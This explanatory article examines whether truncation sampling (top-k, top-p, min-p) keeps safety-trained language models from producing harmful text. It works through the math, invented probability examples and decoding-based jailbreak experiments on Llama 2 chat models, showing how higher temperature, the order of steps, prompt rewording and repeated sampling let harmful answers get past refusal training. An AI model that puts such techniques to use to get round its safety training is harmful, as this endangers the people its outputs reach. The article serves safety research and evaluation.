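# Does truncation sampling keep deployed language models from producing harmful text?

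## How a language model picks words and what truncation removes

Truncation sampling is a method of generating text with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability. Truncation discards the improbable words, and the software draws at random from the rest. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), people who sample from language models almost always combine temperature, the other common setting, with some form of truncation.

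Truncation is relevant to safety because harmful answers have become rare. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and after that training all but a few of the answers to such requests are refusals. If those few depend on improbable words, a setting that discards improbable words might also prevent them without extra work. Whether it does depends on exactly what truncation removes.

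### From probabilities to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, which may hold 50,000 entries or more. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1, called the next-token distribution. The software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it selects a special token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is therefore the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the last.

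Decoding settings are the rules that turn a language model's next-token distributions into text. Changing them does not change the model's parameters. Greedy decoding, the simplest rule, always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same response every time.

Temperature is a number T that divides the scores before the softmax. If s(v) is the score of token v, its probability at temperature T is

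exp(s(v)/T) / Σ exp(s(w)/T),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. At T = 1 the distribution stays as the model computed it. Lower values sharpen it, and as T approaches zero the result approaches greedy decoding. Higher values flatten it. No temperature above zero removes a token, though, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive.

Truncation does remove tokens. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, put all such methods into one form. Let P(v) be the probability of token v at the current step, and let A be the retained set, the tokens that truncation leaves available. The new probability of v is

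P(v)/Z if v is in A, and 0 if it is not,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. Dividing by Z is renormalisation: it scales up the retained tokens so that they again sum to 1. The methods differ only in how they choose A.

- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens.
- Top-p, or nucleus sampling, goes down the ranking from the most probable token and stops as soon as the total probability reaches p.
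- Min-p keeps every token with P(v) ≥ m × P(top), where P(top) is the probability of the most probable token and m is a fraction that the user sets. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, introduced the method and recommended values of m between 0.05 and 0.1.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to break into a house, and its vocabulary has only five tokens that can begin the reply. The probabilities below are invented. The three truncation columns are calculated from the probabilities at temperature 1.

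| First token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Top-k, k = 2 | Top-p, p = 0.9 | Min-p, m = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.396 | 0.750 | 0.652 | 0.612 |
| Sorry | 0.200 | 0.096 | 0.229 | 0.250 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| That | 0.120 | 0.034 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.130 | 0.122 |
| Sure | 0.060 | 0.009 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.061 |
| Step | 0.020 | 0.001 | 0.072 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-p keeps three tokens because the first two total only 0.80 and the third brings the total to 0.92. Min-p sets its threshold at 0.05 × 0.600 = 0.03, so it keeps "Sure" and removes "Step". Temperature moves the probability of "Sure" between 0.009 and 0.125 but never to zero. Top-k and top-p remove "Sure" entirely, while renormalisation after min-p makes it very slightly more probable.

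The settings also interact. If the software applies a temperature of 2 before it truncates, top-p at 0.9 needs four tokens to reach its total, and "Sure" is back in the retained set. *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025) illustrates how both top-p and min-p admit more tokens as the temperature rises.

### Why researchers introduced truncation

Top-k sampling came into use through work on machine-written stories. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, trained models on about 300,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum, averaging 734 words each. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts as it goes and returns the one with the highest overall probability, produced short, generic and repetitive prose. Sampling from the full distribution occasionally picked a very unlikely word, and the text after it got worse because the model's training data contained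 no such mistakes. So they sampled each word from the 10 most probable candidates.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found the same two failures in OpenAI's GPT-2 Large, a much stronger model. Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, while sampling from the full distribution soon produced gibberish. They attributed the gibberish to an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but their combined probability is high enough that a long text is likely to include one. If the tail holds 1 percent of the probability at every step, a 200-token passage has about an 87 percent chance of including at least one tail token.

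A fixed k works poorly because the number of suitable words varies. A small k makes the text bland where hundreds of words would fit, while a large k keeps unsuitable words where only one or two would fit, and renormalisation then raises the probability of those unsuitable words. Holtzman and colleagues proposed top-p so that the number of tokens kept would vary with the distribution, typically between one and a thousand.

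The tail of unlikely words is a by-product of training. For each word in the training text, a model incurs a loss of −log P, where P is the probability it gave that word. The loss grows without limit as P approaches zero, so training pushes the model to give every word at least a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues therefore treat a model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution of the language and a nearly uniform one, and they see truncation as an attempt to undo the mixing. To show the damage the uniform part can do, they mixed a uniform distribution into a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four. The text turned to nonsense as soon as the sampler drew a word that had never followed those four.

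These truncation methods were designed to improve text quality, not safety. Min-p was meant in particular to keep text coherent at high temperatures, though other researchers have since disputed that benefit. In their ethics statement, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that high-temperature sampling might make it easier to get around safety training, but that they knew of no cases of this.

Truncation selects tokens by probability alone, so it removes good words along with bad ones. Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, ran human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles through five open models and counted how often the writer's actual choice fell outside the retained set. The share was about 18 percent at k = 10, and about 8 percent at both k = 50 and p = 0.9. Truncation will also keep a harmful word that is likely in its context, while removing a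 harmless one that is unlikely.

### What safety training leaves behind

After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to prefer some responses over others. In a common form of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model learns to produce responses that earn a high reward, while a penalty holds it close to the base model from which it started. The ideal result has a known formula, which *EXACT* (2026) derives in full. For a prompt x and a response y, it is

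π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_base is the base model's probability, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A very low reward makes the exponential factor very small, but the factor never reaches zero. If a harmful response earns a reward that is 10β below that of a refusal, training divides its odds against the refusal by e^10, or about 22,000. It remains possible all the same. Real training only approximates this ideal, but the softmax leads to the same place, since finite scores give positive probabilities (rounding in the computer's arithmetic aside).

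Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call such training support-preserving, where the support is the set of outputs with a probability above zero. They argue that much current safety training is support-preserving. They also report that harm rates level off above zero when filters screen the outputs, but this evidence is weaker than their conceptual argument because they used a keyword test to identify harmful outputs.

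*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proved within a formal framework that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and longer prompts can make it more likely. On this account, training that weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model unsafe against people who search for such prompts.

The harm probability, h, is the probability that one sampled response to a given prompt is harmful, under stated decoding settings and according to a stated judge. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) call this quantity query-risk in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models, without trying to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests under greedy decoding. When they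 sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0 percent of the requests.

The measured failure rate depends on how answers are judged as well as on the model. In a repeated-sampling test in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), every request got at least one answer that contained none of the refusal phrases on a list. A judge that checks only for those phrases would score this as a complete failure of the safety training, but some of the answers were incoherent strings that reused words from the request.

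Providers of large hosted models also report harmless response rates below 100 percent. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives Claude Opus 4.1 a rate of 98.76 percent on requests that violate the company's usage policy. The implied harmful response rate of 1.24 percent is an average over many prompts, so the probability for a particular prompt could be well above or below it.

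### Unreachable or less frequent

Every response that a model can produce is a path through a tree whose branches are the possible next tokens. Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, describe truncation as pruning this tree, so that the remaining paths are exactly the responses with a probability above zero. If truncation removes any token of a response at the step where it is needed, the model cannot produce that exact response. Garcés Arias and colleagues point out that whether a response is reachable depends on both the model and the decoding rule, so a change to either can alter it.

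The claim that truncation helps with safety could mean that it makes harmful responses unreachable, so that h is exactly zero, or that it makes them less frequent, so that h falls but stays positive. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* draws a similar distinction for safety training, which its evidence suggests may provide "probabilistic suppression rather than robust behavioral exclusion".

The same dangerous instructions can be worded in countless ways, so truncation makes them unreachable only if it cuts every wording at some step. In the five-token example, top-p removes the replies that begin with "Sure", but a reply that begins with "That" is still available, and it might continue as a refusal or as a set of instructions.

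Even the weaker claim needs evidence. Renormalisation raises the probability of each retained token or leaves it unchanged, and these gains multiply over a whole response, so any harmful response that stays reachable is at least as probable after truncation as before. Truncation therefore lowers h only if the harmful responses it removes had more total probability than the remaining harmful responses gain.

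The difference between the two claims grows with use. If N responses are independent draws, each with the same harm probability h, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

1 − (1 − h)^N.

With h = 0.0001 and N = 10,000, the chance of at least one harmful output is about 63 percent. If truncation cuts h to a tenth, 0.00001, the chance over the same 10,000 draws drops to just under 10 percent, but after 100,000 draws it is back at 63 percent. If h = 0, the chance is zero for every N. Angell and colleagues consider a service with a million queries a day and a harm probability of one in a million. It would produce one harmful output a day on average, and the chance of at least one on any given day is again about 63 percent.

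Who controls h and N depends on how people access the model. Under a restricted API, the model runs on the provider's servers, and the provider decides which decoding settings a caller may change. The provider can also limit the number of requests and add its own instructions. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on its claude.ai website, with safety instructions, than through the API without them. With open weights, anyone can download the model's parameters and run them with any decoding settings. Popular free software for running models, such as Hugging Face Transformers and vLLM, offers min-p, and a library's defaults may apply some truncation the user didn't choose. A user who wants the rare responses can turn off all truncation, raise the temperature and draw as many samples as the hardware allows.

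## What can be proved about harmful text under truncation

The definitions of top-k, top-p and min-p determine, without any experiment, which responses a model can still produce for a given prompt. For top-p, they also limit how much more probable a surviving response can become. Whether truncation removes the harmful responses depends on the model's probabilities, so the definitions give only the conditions under which it does.

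### The probability of a whole response

Let P_t be the probability that the model gives to token number t of a response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Let Z_t be the retained mass at that step, meaning the total probability of the retained tokens before renormalisation. Li and colleagues write the probability of a complete response under truncation as the product of its renormalised token probabilities. For a response of T tokens this gives

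Q = (P_1/Z_1) × (P_2/Z_2) × … × (P_T/Z_T)

if every token lies in the retained set at its step, and Q = 0 if any token does not.

If no token is missing, Q equals the original probability of the response divided by the product of all T retained masses.

Top-p limits how far this division can raise the probability, because the tokens it retains always have a total probability of at least p. At one step, then, a token's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/p. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, use this one-step limit in a proof about why models get stuck repeating themselves. Multiplying it over T tokens gives

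Q ≤ P × p^(−T),

where P is the probability of the whole response without truncation. This extension to whole responses is a short derivation from the definition of top-p, and it holds for any text, harmful or not. With p = 0.95 and T = 100 the limit is a factor of about 169. With p = 0.99 it is 2.7, and with p = 0.9 it is about 38,000.

A response reaches the limit only if the retained mass equals p at every step, and the mass is usually somewhat higher. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured it on human-written text in five open models and found an average of 0.96 at p = 0.95. Truncation still makes a 100-token response with that average at least 59 times as likely, because the product of 100 masses with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. Chat models probably show smaller increases because, as Li and colleagues note, training after pretraining often sharpens a model's distributions.

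At p = 0.95, top-p can raise the probability of one exact 100-token response by a factor of up to 169, but it also removes other responses. How much it can raise h, the total probability of all harmful responses, depends on how early the outcome is settled. If the first j tokens determine whether a response is harmful, whatever comes after them, top-p can raise h by a factor of at most p^(−j), because later steps only move probability between responses whose harmfulness is already fixed. For p = 0.95, the limit is 1.05 if the first token settles the outcome and 1.29 if the first five do. If a response can turn harmful at any point up to its hundredth token, the limit is 169, or whatever smaller factor brings h to 1. Truncation can also reduce h to zero, so no similar limit applies to how much it can lower h.

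The gain also differs between responses. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Kempton and Burrell of the same factor, the reciprocal of the product of retained masses, which they called "local normalization distortion". They compared ordinary truncation with a version that renormalises once over whole responses, which is equivalent to drawing complete responses from the full distribution and discarding any that contain a removed token. In that version, all surviving responses gain by the same factor, so the odds between a refusal and a surviving harmful answer do not change. Ordinary truncation shifts the odds towards responses that pass through steps with a low retained mass. Kempton and Burrell found that the variation in this factor between responses matters, not its average.

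This variation could raise the probability of harmful text more than that of refusals. A stock refusal consists mostly of near-certain tokens, so its retained mass stays close to 1 and its probability rises little. A long set of harmful instructions has more points at which several words would fit, so the probability of each exact version that survives truncation rises more. This is an inference from the formula, as Kempton and Burrell studied the quality and diversity of text, not its harmfulness.

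### Retained mass under min-p and top-k

Min-p and top-k do not guarantee a comparable minimum for the retained mass. Min-p always keeps the most probable token, but it can remove all the others. Suppose the most probable token has a probability of 0.2 and 81 others share the remaining 0.8 equally, with just under 0.01 each. With the min-p fraction at 0.05, the threshold is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so min-p removes all 81. The retained mass is 0.2, so the surviving token becomes five times as probable, whereas top-p at 0.95 can raise a token's probability by a factor of at most about 1.05.

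Top-k has the same weakness when many tokens are about equally probable. If 1,000 tokens have a probability of 0.001 each, top-k with k = 40 keeps tokens with a total probability of 0.04 and makes each remaining token 25 times as probable. Three such steps multiply the probability of a response by more than 15,000 if its tokens are kept each time.

A finite vocabulary does impose a minimum on the retained mass, but it is too low to be useful. With 50,000 tokens, the minimum is 0.0008 for top-k at 40 and about 0.0004 for min-p at 0.05. The retained mass is much higher in actual text. Garcés Arias and colleagues found an average of 0.82 at k = 10 and 0.92 at k = 50, but they did not test min-p.

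The lack of a floor matters less at the step where a model starts to refuse or comply. All three methods keep the most probable token, so the retained mass is at least that token's probability. If the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.97, truncation can raise any other token's probability at that step by at most about 3 percent of its original value. Large gains require a flat distribution, which is more likely midway through an open-ended answer or at a high temperature.

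### Unlikely tokens and unlikely responses

Truncation tests each token separately, without computing the probability of the whole response, so a very rare response can pass every test. For example, a harmful response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. A user who sampled without truncation would see it about once in 38,000 tries. If each token is the most probable one at its step, as it must be with a probability of 0.9, then top-k, top-p and min-p all keep it, and greedy decoding would produce the response every time. Top-p at 0.95 can raise the response's probability to as much as 0.0045.

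A much more common response can fail the test. Suppose a refusal begins with a token of probability 0.96, and a harmful answer begins with a token of probability 0.04, after which each of its tokens has probability 1. Without truncation, the harmful answer appears in 4 percent of samples and is about 1,500 times as probable as the 100-token response above. Top-p at 0.95 removes the harmful answer because the refusal token alone reaches the required total.

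Top-p can remove a token only if its probability is at most 1 − p, because otherwise the tokens ranked above it could not add up to p. Top-p at 0.95 therefore never removes a token with a probability above 0.05, and neither does min-p at 0.05. Top-k at 40 never removes one above 1/41, or about 0.024. If every token in a response is above the limit for the method used, the response can still be sampled, however small its total probability. For example, ten tokens in a row with a probability of 0.06 each have a joint probability of less than one in a trillion, but top-p at 0.95 keeps them all.

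The harm probability alone isn't enough to predict whether truncation will help. Truncation may remove every harmful answer if they are rare because each has to begin with a token to which the model assigns very low probability. But harmful answers can also be rare because each requires a long series of moderately likely tokens, and then truncation may leave all of them reachable.

### Refusal or compliance at the first token

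The effect of truncation depends heavily on the exact settings, as a single step shows. Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the model assigns a probability of 0.97 to a first token that begins a refusal, 0.01 to one that begins a compliant answer, and 0.001 to each of twenty others. These probabilities are invented. The table gives the chance, calculated from the definitions, that the answer begins with the compliant token under each setting.

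| Truncation | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2, applied before truncation | Temperature 2, applied after truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 1.0% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0 | 6.0% | 0 |
| Min-p, m = 0.05 | 0 | 9.2% | 0 |

At temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 keeps only the refusal token, because that token's probability of 0.97 already exceeds 0.95. Min-p also keeps only the refusal token, because no other token reaches its threshold of 0.05 × 0.97 = 0.0485. Top-p at 0.99 keeps the compliant token as well, since 0.97 falls short of 0.99 and the compliant token is next in order. Top-k at 40 keeps all 22 tokens. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) states more generally that top-k keeps its k tokens whatever their probability, while the outcome under top-p depends on how strongly the model concentrates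 its probability on refusal.

Chen and Wang prove exactly when truncation leaves a single token. For top-p with p above one half, this happens when the token's own probability is at least p. For min-p, it happens when the token is more than 1/m times as probable as the runner-up (20 times for m = 0.05). Truncation then makes a nearly certain continuation certain. Their paper studies repetition loops, where this is a fault because the model can no longer leave the loop. The condition depends only on the probabilities, so it applies equally to a refusal, where it is useful because it rules out any other continuation.

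They also checked the criteria against the full distributions of four open models, at about 160,000 positions per model, and found no disagreement. Without truncation, the chance of leaving a loop was sometimes as low as two in ten trillion but never zero. This confirms in real models what the formulas imply, that sampling alone never makes a continuation certain and truncation often does.

#### Temperature before or after truncation

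The last two columns of the table differ only in whether temperature or truncation is applied first. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. This reduces the ratio of the refusal token's probability to the compliant token's from 97 to about 10. If truncation comes next, min-p keeps the compliant token because that ratio is within its limit of 20. It removes the other twenty tokens, which are still too improbable, and renormalisation adds part of their probability to the compliant token. In this case, min-p raises the chance of a harmful opening to 9.2 percent, from 5.8 percent at the same temperature without truncation.

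If truncation comes first, top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05 work on the original distribution and keep only the refusal token, so temperature has no effect. Chen and Wang prove that, in general, no temperature can change which tokens survive when truncation comes first. When temperature comes first, the ratio that min-p requires changes from 1/m to (1/m)^T, where T is now the temperature. In the example, the compliant token returns once the temperature reaches about 1.53.

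Top-p is more fragile in this example. Applying a temperature of only 1.1 first lowers the refusal token's probability to just under 0.95. Top-p then adds the next most likely token, which is the compliant one, with a probability of 1.5 percent.

A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. With top-p at 0.9, a token is guaranteed to be the only survivor if its probability is at least 0.9. Chen and Wang calculate that applying a temperature of 0.7 first lowers this threshold to 0.823. Widely used software packages apply temperature and truncation in different orders, so two systems with identical settings can have different sets of reachable responses.

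#### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that one token amounts to a refusal. Real first tokens can be ambiguous, as "That" was in the earlier five-token example, and a model that begins to refuse can still produce harmful text a few sentences later. To prevent this, truncation has to remove the tokens that lead to harmful text at every point where the model could turn to it.

### Does the theory behind truncation cover harmful text?

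Two theoretical papers justify truncation as a way to correct the model's mistakes. If harmful answers were mistakes of the same type, the argument would apply to them too.

Hewitt and colleagues treat a language model's distribution as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one, and use this to bound the probability of a token that is impossible in the true distribution. Such a token gets its probability only from the nearly uniform part. If the true distribution makes up a share λ of the mixture and the vocabulary has V tokens, the token's probability is at most roughly (1 − λ)/V. With their example minimum of 0.8 for λ and a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound is about 0.000004.

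Any token with a probability well above this bound must be possible in the true distribution, so Hewitt and colleagues think truncation should keep it. They criticise top-p for removing such tokens. For example, GPT-2 Large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after the opening "Donald", so top-p at 0.95 removes every other continuation. Top-p also removes the compliant token in the example above. That token's probability of 0.01 is about 2,500 times the bound, so on this theory top-p is wrong to remove it, and the protection in the example comes from what Hewitt and colleagues regard as a defect.

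Their own method, eta-sampling, removes a token only if its probability is below both a small fixed limit, around 0.0009, and a second limit that depends on how spread out the distribution is. In the example, it keeps the compliant token and the twenty others. A sampler that follows the theory more closely would therefore give less protection here than top-p at 0.95.

In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) reach a similar conclusion without assuming a mixture. They assume that the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than some amount δ. Each token then receives at least e^(−δ) times its true probability. The possible tokens together receive at least e^(−δ), so any impossible token receives at most 1 − e^(−δ). A sampler that discards every token with a model probability at or below 1 − e^(−δ)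 therefore discards every impossible token. This threshold is about 0.01 for δ = 0.01 and about 0.095 for δ = 0.1.

The guarantee is that every token that survives is possible in the true distribution, but the sampler also discards possible tokens, as Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge. They add that if a model gives a poor token more probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the poor token and keep the good one. Their proposed remedy uses the structure of the model's output layer, which computes scores for the whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of numbers and so cannot represent every distribution. This lets their sampler keep some improbable tokens and reject more probable ones, but it still tests only whether a token is possible in the language, not whether it is safe.

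#### Harmful text as possible text

Both arguments depend on what the true distribution is. Finlayson and colleagues concede that the term has no exact meaning for natural language, and they use the distribution behind internet text instead. The internet presumably contains insults, extremist propaganda and instructions for committing crimes. If so, these texts are possible in the true distribution, and a method that removes only impossible tokens would not remove them. Neither paper measured how much harmful text the training data contained, so this step is an inference, but it requires only that such text occurs at all.

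Researchers introduced truncation to prevent gibberish, but clear dangerous instructions are ordinary prose. Once a model has begun to write them, each next word may be as predictable as in a recipe, in which case truncation makes the instructions more coherent.

A defender of truncation could argue that safety training changes the true distribution to the one the developer wants, in which harmful answers have a probability of zero and a harmful token is an error. The theorem of Finlayson and colleagues does apply under this definition. In the example, if the developer wants a refusal every time, its true probability is 1. The model gives it 0.97, so a threshold of 0.03 is high enough to remove the compliant token.

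The same threshold has to work for every prompt. The guarantee needs a threshold of 0.4 for a prompt that the model refuses with probability 0.6, but 0.9 for one that it refuses with probability 0.1, and a threshold of 0.9 would remove the refusal too. People who try to get around safety training look for prompts that the model rarely refuses. The redefinition also fails once the model has started a harmful answer. A distribution that contains no harmful answers does not specify what should follow the first half of one, so the model's error at the next token cannot be measured.

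### Local cuts over a long text

Truncation removes a great many texts of every kind, even if it is not aimed at harmful ones. Two papers from 2026 formally describe these losses.

Garcés Arias and colleagues define a blind spot as the tokens that a human writer would accept at some point in a text but that lie outside the retained set. At p = 0.95, 3.9 percent of the tokens the writers chose were in the blind spot. If these exclusions were independent, a passage of 100 human-written tokens would have about a 2 percent chance of being reachable word for word. Garcés Arias and colleagues warn that the exclusions may not be independent, so the rate for passages can't be calculated from the rate for single tokens alone. Still, the single-token rate suggests that truncation makes many harmful passages unreachable in one particular wording, at least if the model has not memorised them.

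Truncation mainly excludes words that carry content. In a separate analysis of three GPT-2 models at k = 10, it excluded 42.4 percent of the tokens in nouns, verbs and other content words, but only 12.0 percent of those in function words such as "the" and "of". At k = 50 the figures were 24.4 and 2.7 percent. The study does not test whether this makes dangerous answers less useful. It might, because instructions for making something depend on exact names and quantities, but a newer model that knows the right name may well rank it first.

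In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) work out how such losses build up over a whole response. They show that, under any rule that keeps the top-ranked tokens, the share of valid responses to a prompt that stays reachable is exactly a product with one factor per step. Each factor is the average share of the remaining valid continuations that survive the cut at that step.

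Their main theorem covers steps where valid and invalid tokens are mixed in the ranking. For example, suppose that at each of 100 steps, any cutoff strict enough to keep the chance of an invalid token at 1 percent or less also removes at least 10 percent of the valid continuations. Then a rule that produces valid text 90 percent of the time can reach at most about 1 in 12,500 of the valid responses. The theorem assumes that the sampler picks uniformly among the retained tokens, which real samplers do not do.

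They also found such mixing in practice. They had a Qwen model complete a story after each of many possible next tokens, down to rank 80,000, and had another model judge the completions. The share of retained tokens that were valid dropped sharply as the cutoff moved down the ranking, but valid tokens kept appearing at much lower ranks. Larger models ranked the tokens only slightly better.

The product formula does not depend on what "valid" means, so it also holds for the set of harmful responses of a given length. If truncation removes 5 percent of the harmful continuations at each of 100 steps, only 0.6 percent of the harmful responses remain reachable. That can still be a large number. If the model had two harmful continuations at each step, there were about 10^30 harmful responses before truncation, and more than 10^27 remain. These figures also count responses without weighing them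 by probability. The remaining responses tend to be made of more probable tokens, and renormalisation raises their probability further, so the probability of harm may hardly change.

The theorem about mixed rankings is harder to apply to harmful text. Banayeeanzade and colleagues count a token as valid if at least one valid response can follow it. If we replace "valid" with "harmless", almost every token qualifies, because a model that has written "Sure" can still go on to decline. The harm comes from a sequence of words, each acceptable in some other sentence, so a cutoff based on the rank of single tokens has few harmful tokens to remove until the answer is already harmful.

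#### Checking every response

For one prompt and one fixed set of decoding settings, one could in principle prove that h is zero by following every branch of the truncated tree and judging every response. Li and colleagues built a method that searches such a tree systematically, without visiting the same response twice, and they note that with enough steps it would find everything the sampler can produce. They designed it to improve answers to mathematics and coding questions, and in their main comparison they collected two to eight responses per question.

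Checking every answer that truncation allows is infeasible for answers of ordinary length, because keeping two tokens at each of 100 steps allows about 10^30 different answers. A full check could work for very short outputs, such as a yes or a no, or where truncation leaves a single token at nearly every step. Checking only some answers proves much less. According to *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026), a model can give a safe answer while a substantial part of its probability lies on harmful ones, and testers who look only at greedy output can miss differences in safety between models.

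### Why an exclusion holds for one prompt only

The retained set at each step depends on the model's next-token distribution, which depends on all the text so far, including the user's request, the earlier conversation and any instructions from the provider. A proof that truncation removes a response after one prompt therefore doesn't show that it removes the same response after another, even if the prompts differ by only one word.

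In the refusal example, a small change in the probabilities is enough for top-p to keep the compliant token. Suppose the user rewords the request, and the refusal token falls from 0.97 to 0.94 while the compliant token rises from 0.01 to 0.04, with the remaining 0.02 spread over the same twenty tokens. The refusal token alone no longer reaches the top-p threshold of 0.95, so top-p also keeps the compliant token, which then has a 4.1 percent chance of being sampled. Min-p at 0.05 still removes the compliant token, because the threshold is 0.047, but would keep it if the two probabilities were 0.93 and 0.05. The definitions of top-p and min-p don't limit how far rewording can move the probabilities, so the size of the effect in real models has to be measured.

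Truncation can also remove refusals. If a prompt gives the compliant token a probability of 0.96, top-p at 0.95 keeps only that token, so the model cannot refuse at that step. Truncation raises the probability of the tokens that were already most likely at each step, which usually favors refusal when a well-trained model receives an ordinary harmful request but favors compliance when an attack succeeds.

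Wolf's proof, described earlier, makes this more than a remote possibility, at least within its formal framework. Truncation leaves the model's own distributions unchanged, so a prompt that triggers the harmful behaviour still exists. By the top-p bound, truncation can multiply the probability of harmless responses, like any others, by at most p^(−T). Suppose a prompt leads the untruncated model to give a harmful answer with a probability of 0.999, which leaves harmless answers a total probability of 0.001. With p = 0.95 and responses of at most 100 tokens, truncation can raise that total to at most 0.169, so the probability of a harmful answer is still at least 0.83.

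## Experiments that vary top-k, top-p and temperature

Researchers have measured how often models switch from refusing to complying when the decoding settings change. They give models a fixed list of harmful requests under different settings, and a judge, usually another language model, decides which answers are harmful. Studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of requests that get a harmful answer, which depends heavily on how many tries each request gets.

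### The first large sweep

In 2023 Huang and colleagues at Princeton University pointed out that developers usually tested the safety of open models under a single decoding setup. Meta, for example, had reported violation rates below 5 percent for its Llama 2 chat models. The default setup used a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.1, which is close to greedy decoding. At that temperature, a token twice as probable as another becomes 1,024 times as probable.

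Huang and colleagues gave 100 malicious instructions to 11 open models from the Vicuna, MPT, Falcon and Llama 2 families while varying temperature, top-k and top-p. They ran the models with and without a system prompt, the instructions a developer places before the user's request. The attack success rate rose above 95 percent across the 11 models, and from 0 to 95 percent for models with safety training. Only two of the 11, the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, had documented safety training, so the results for the other nine provide little evidence about whether decoding settings can undo such training.

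For the two chat models, Huang and colleagues drew eight answers under every setting. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculated that this gave each request 392 tries across the 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and the attack counted as successful if the judge rated that answer harmful. If a single try has a 1 percent chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed about 98 percent of the time. Much of the rise to 95 percent could therefore come from the extra tries.

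The same problem affects a comparison in the original paper. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, Huang and colleagues reported 89 percent success for their method and 31 percent for another method that searches for text to append to the request, but they tested the other method with only one answer per request, under one setting. Human evaluators found harmful instructions in only somewhat more than half of the answers that counted as misaligned, so the reported success rate may overstate how often Huang and colleagues' method produced anything usable.

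Huang and colleagues also proposed a remedy called generation-aware alignment. They trained the smaller chat model on answers generated under many different decoding settings, and the success rate of their attack fell from 95 to 69 percent. This drop may understate the improvement. If every request had the same probability of producing a harmful answer on each try, a 95 percent success rate over 392 tries would imply a probability of 0.76 percent, and a 69 percent rate would imply 0.30 percent, a reduction of about three fifths. Real requests differ widely, so the actual reduction could be larger or smaller, but the attack still worked on most requests after the training.

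### The setting and the number of tries

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on both Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of more tries. They drew 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings and extended the temperature range from 1.0 to 2.0. With one answer per request, the attack success rate stayed near 20 percent except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in 49 tries rose with temperature, k and p.

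The two results are compatible because temperature affected requests differently. As it rose, the chance of a harmful answer fell for many requests but went from almost zero to small for others. These changes cancelled out in the average but not over 49 tries, because a request with a 4 percent chance per try has an 86 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

Some of the best experimental evidence in favour of truncation is that a low k or a low p reduced the number of requests from which a persistent user could get a harmful answer within 49 tries. It made almost no difference on average for a user who asked only once. This is probably because strict truncation makes a model give its most probable kind of answer more reliably, whether that answer is harmless or harmful.

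Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that attack success rises when a user combines varied sampling with many tries, and that the setting alone doesn't explain the rise. In a further test, they took 160 requests from another study and, without disguising them, drew 50 answers to each from the smaller Llama 2 chat model at temperature 2.0. At least one answer was harmful for 83 percent of the requests. The best specialised attack in the other study had reached 88 percent with a slightly different judge. However, many of the 160 requests were not clearly harmful, and the other study had reported 31 percent success from asking this model once.

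#### Errors by the judge

Repeated tries also multiply the judge's mistakes. For a single try per request, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected attack success rate as

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

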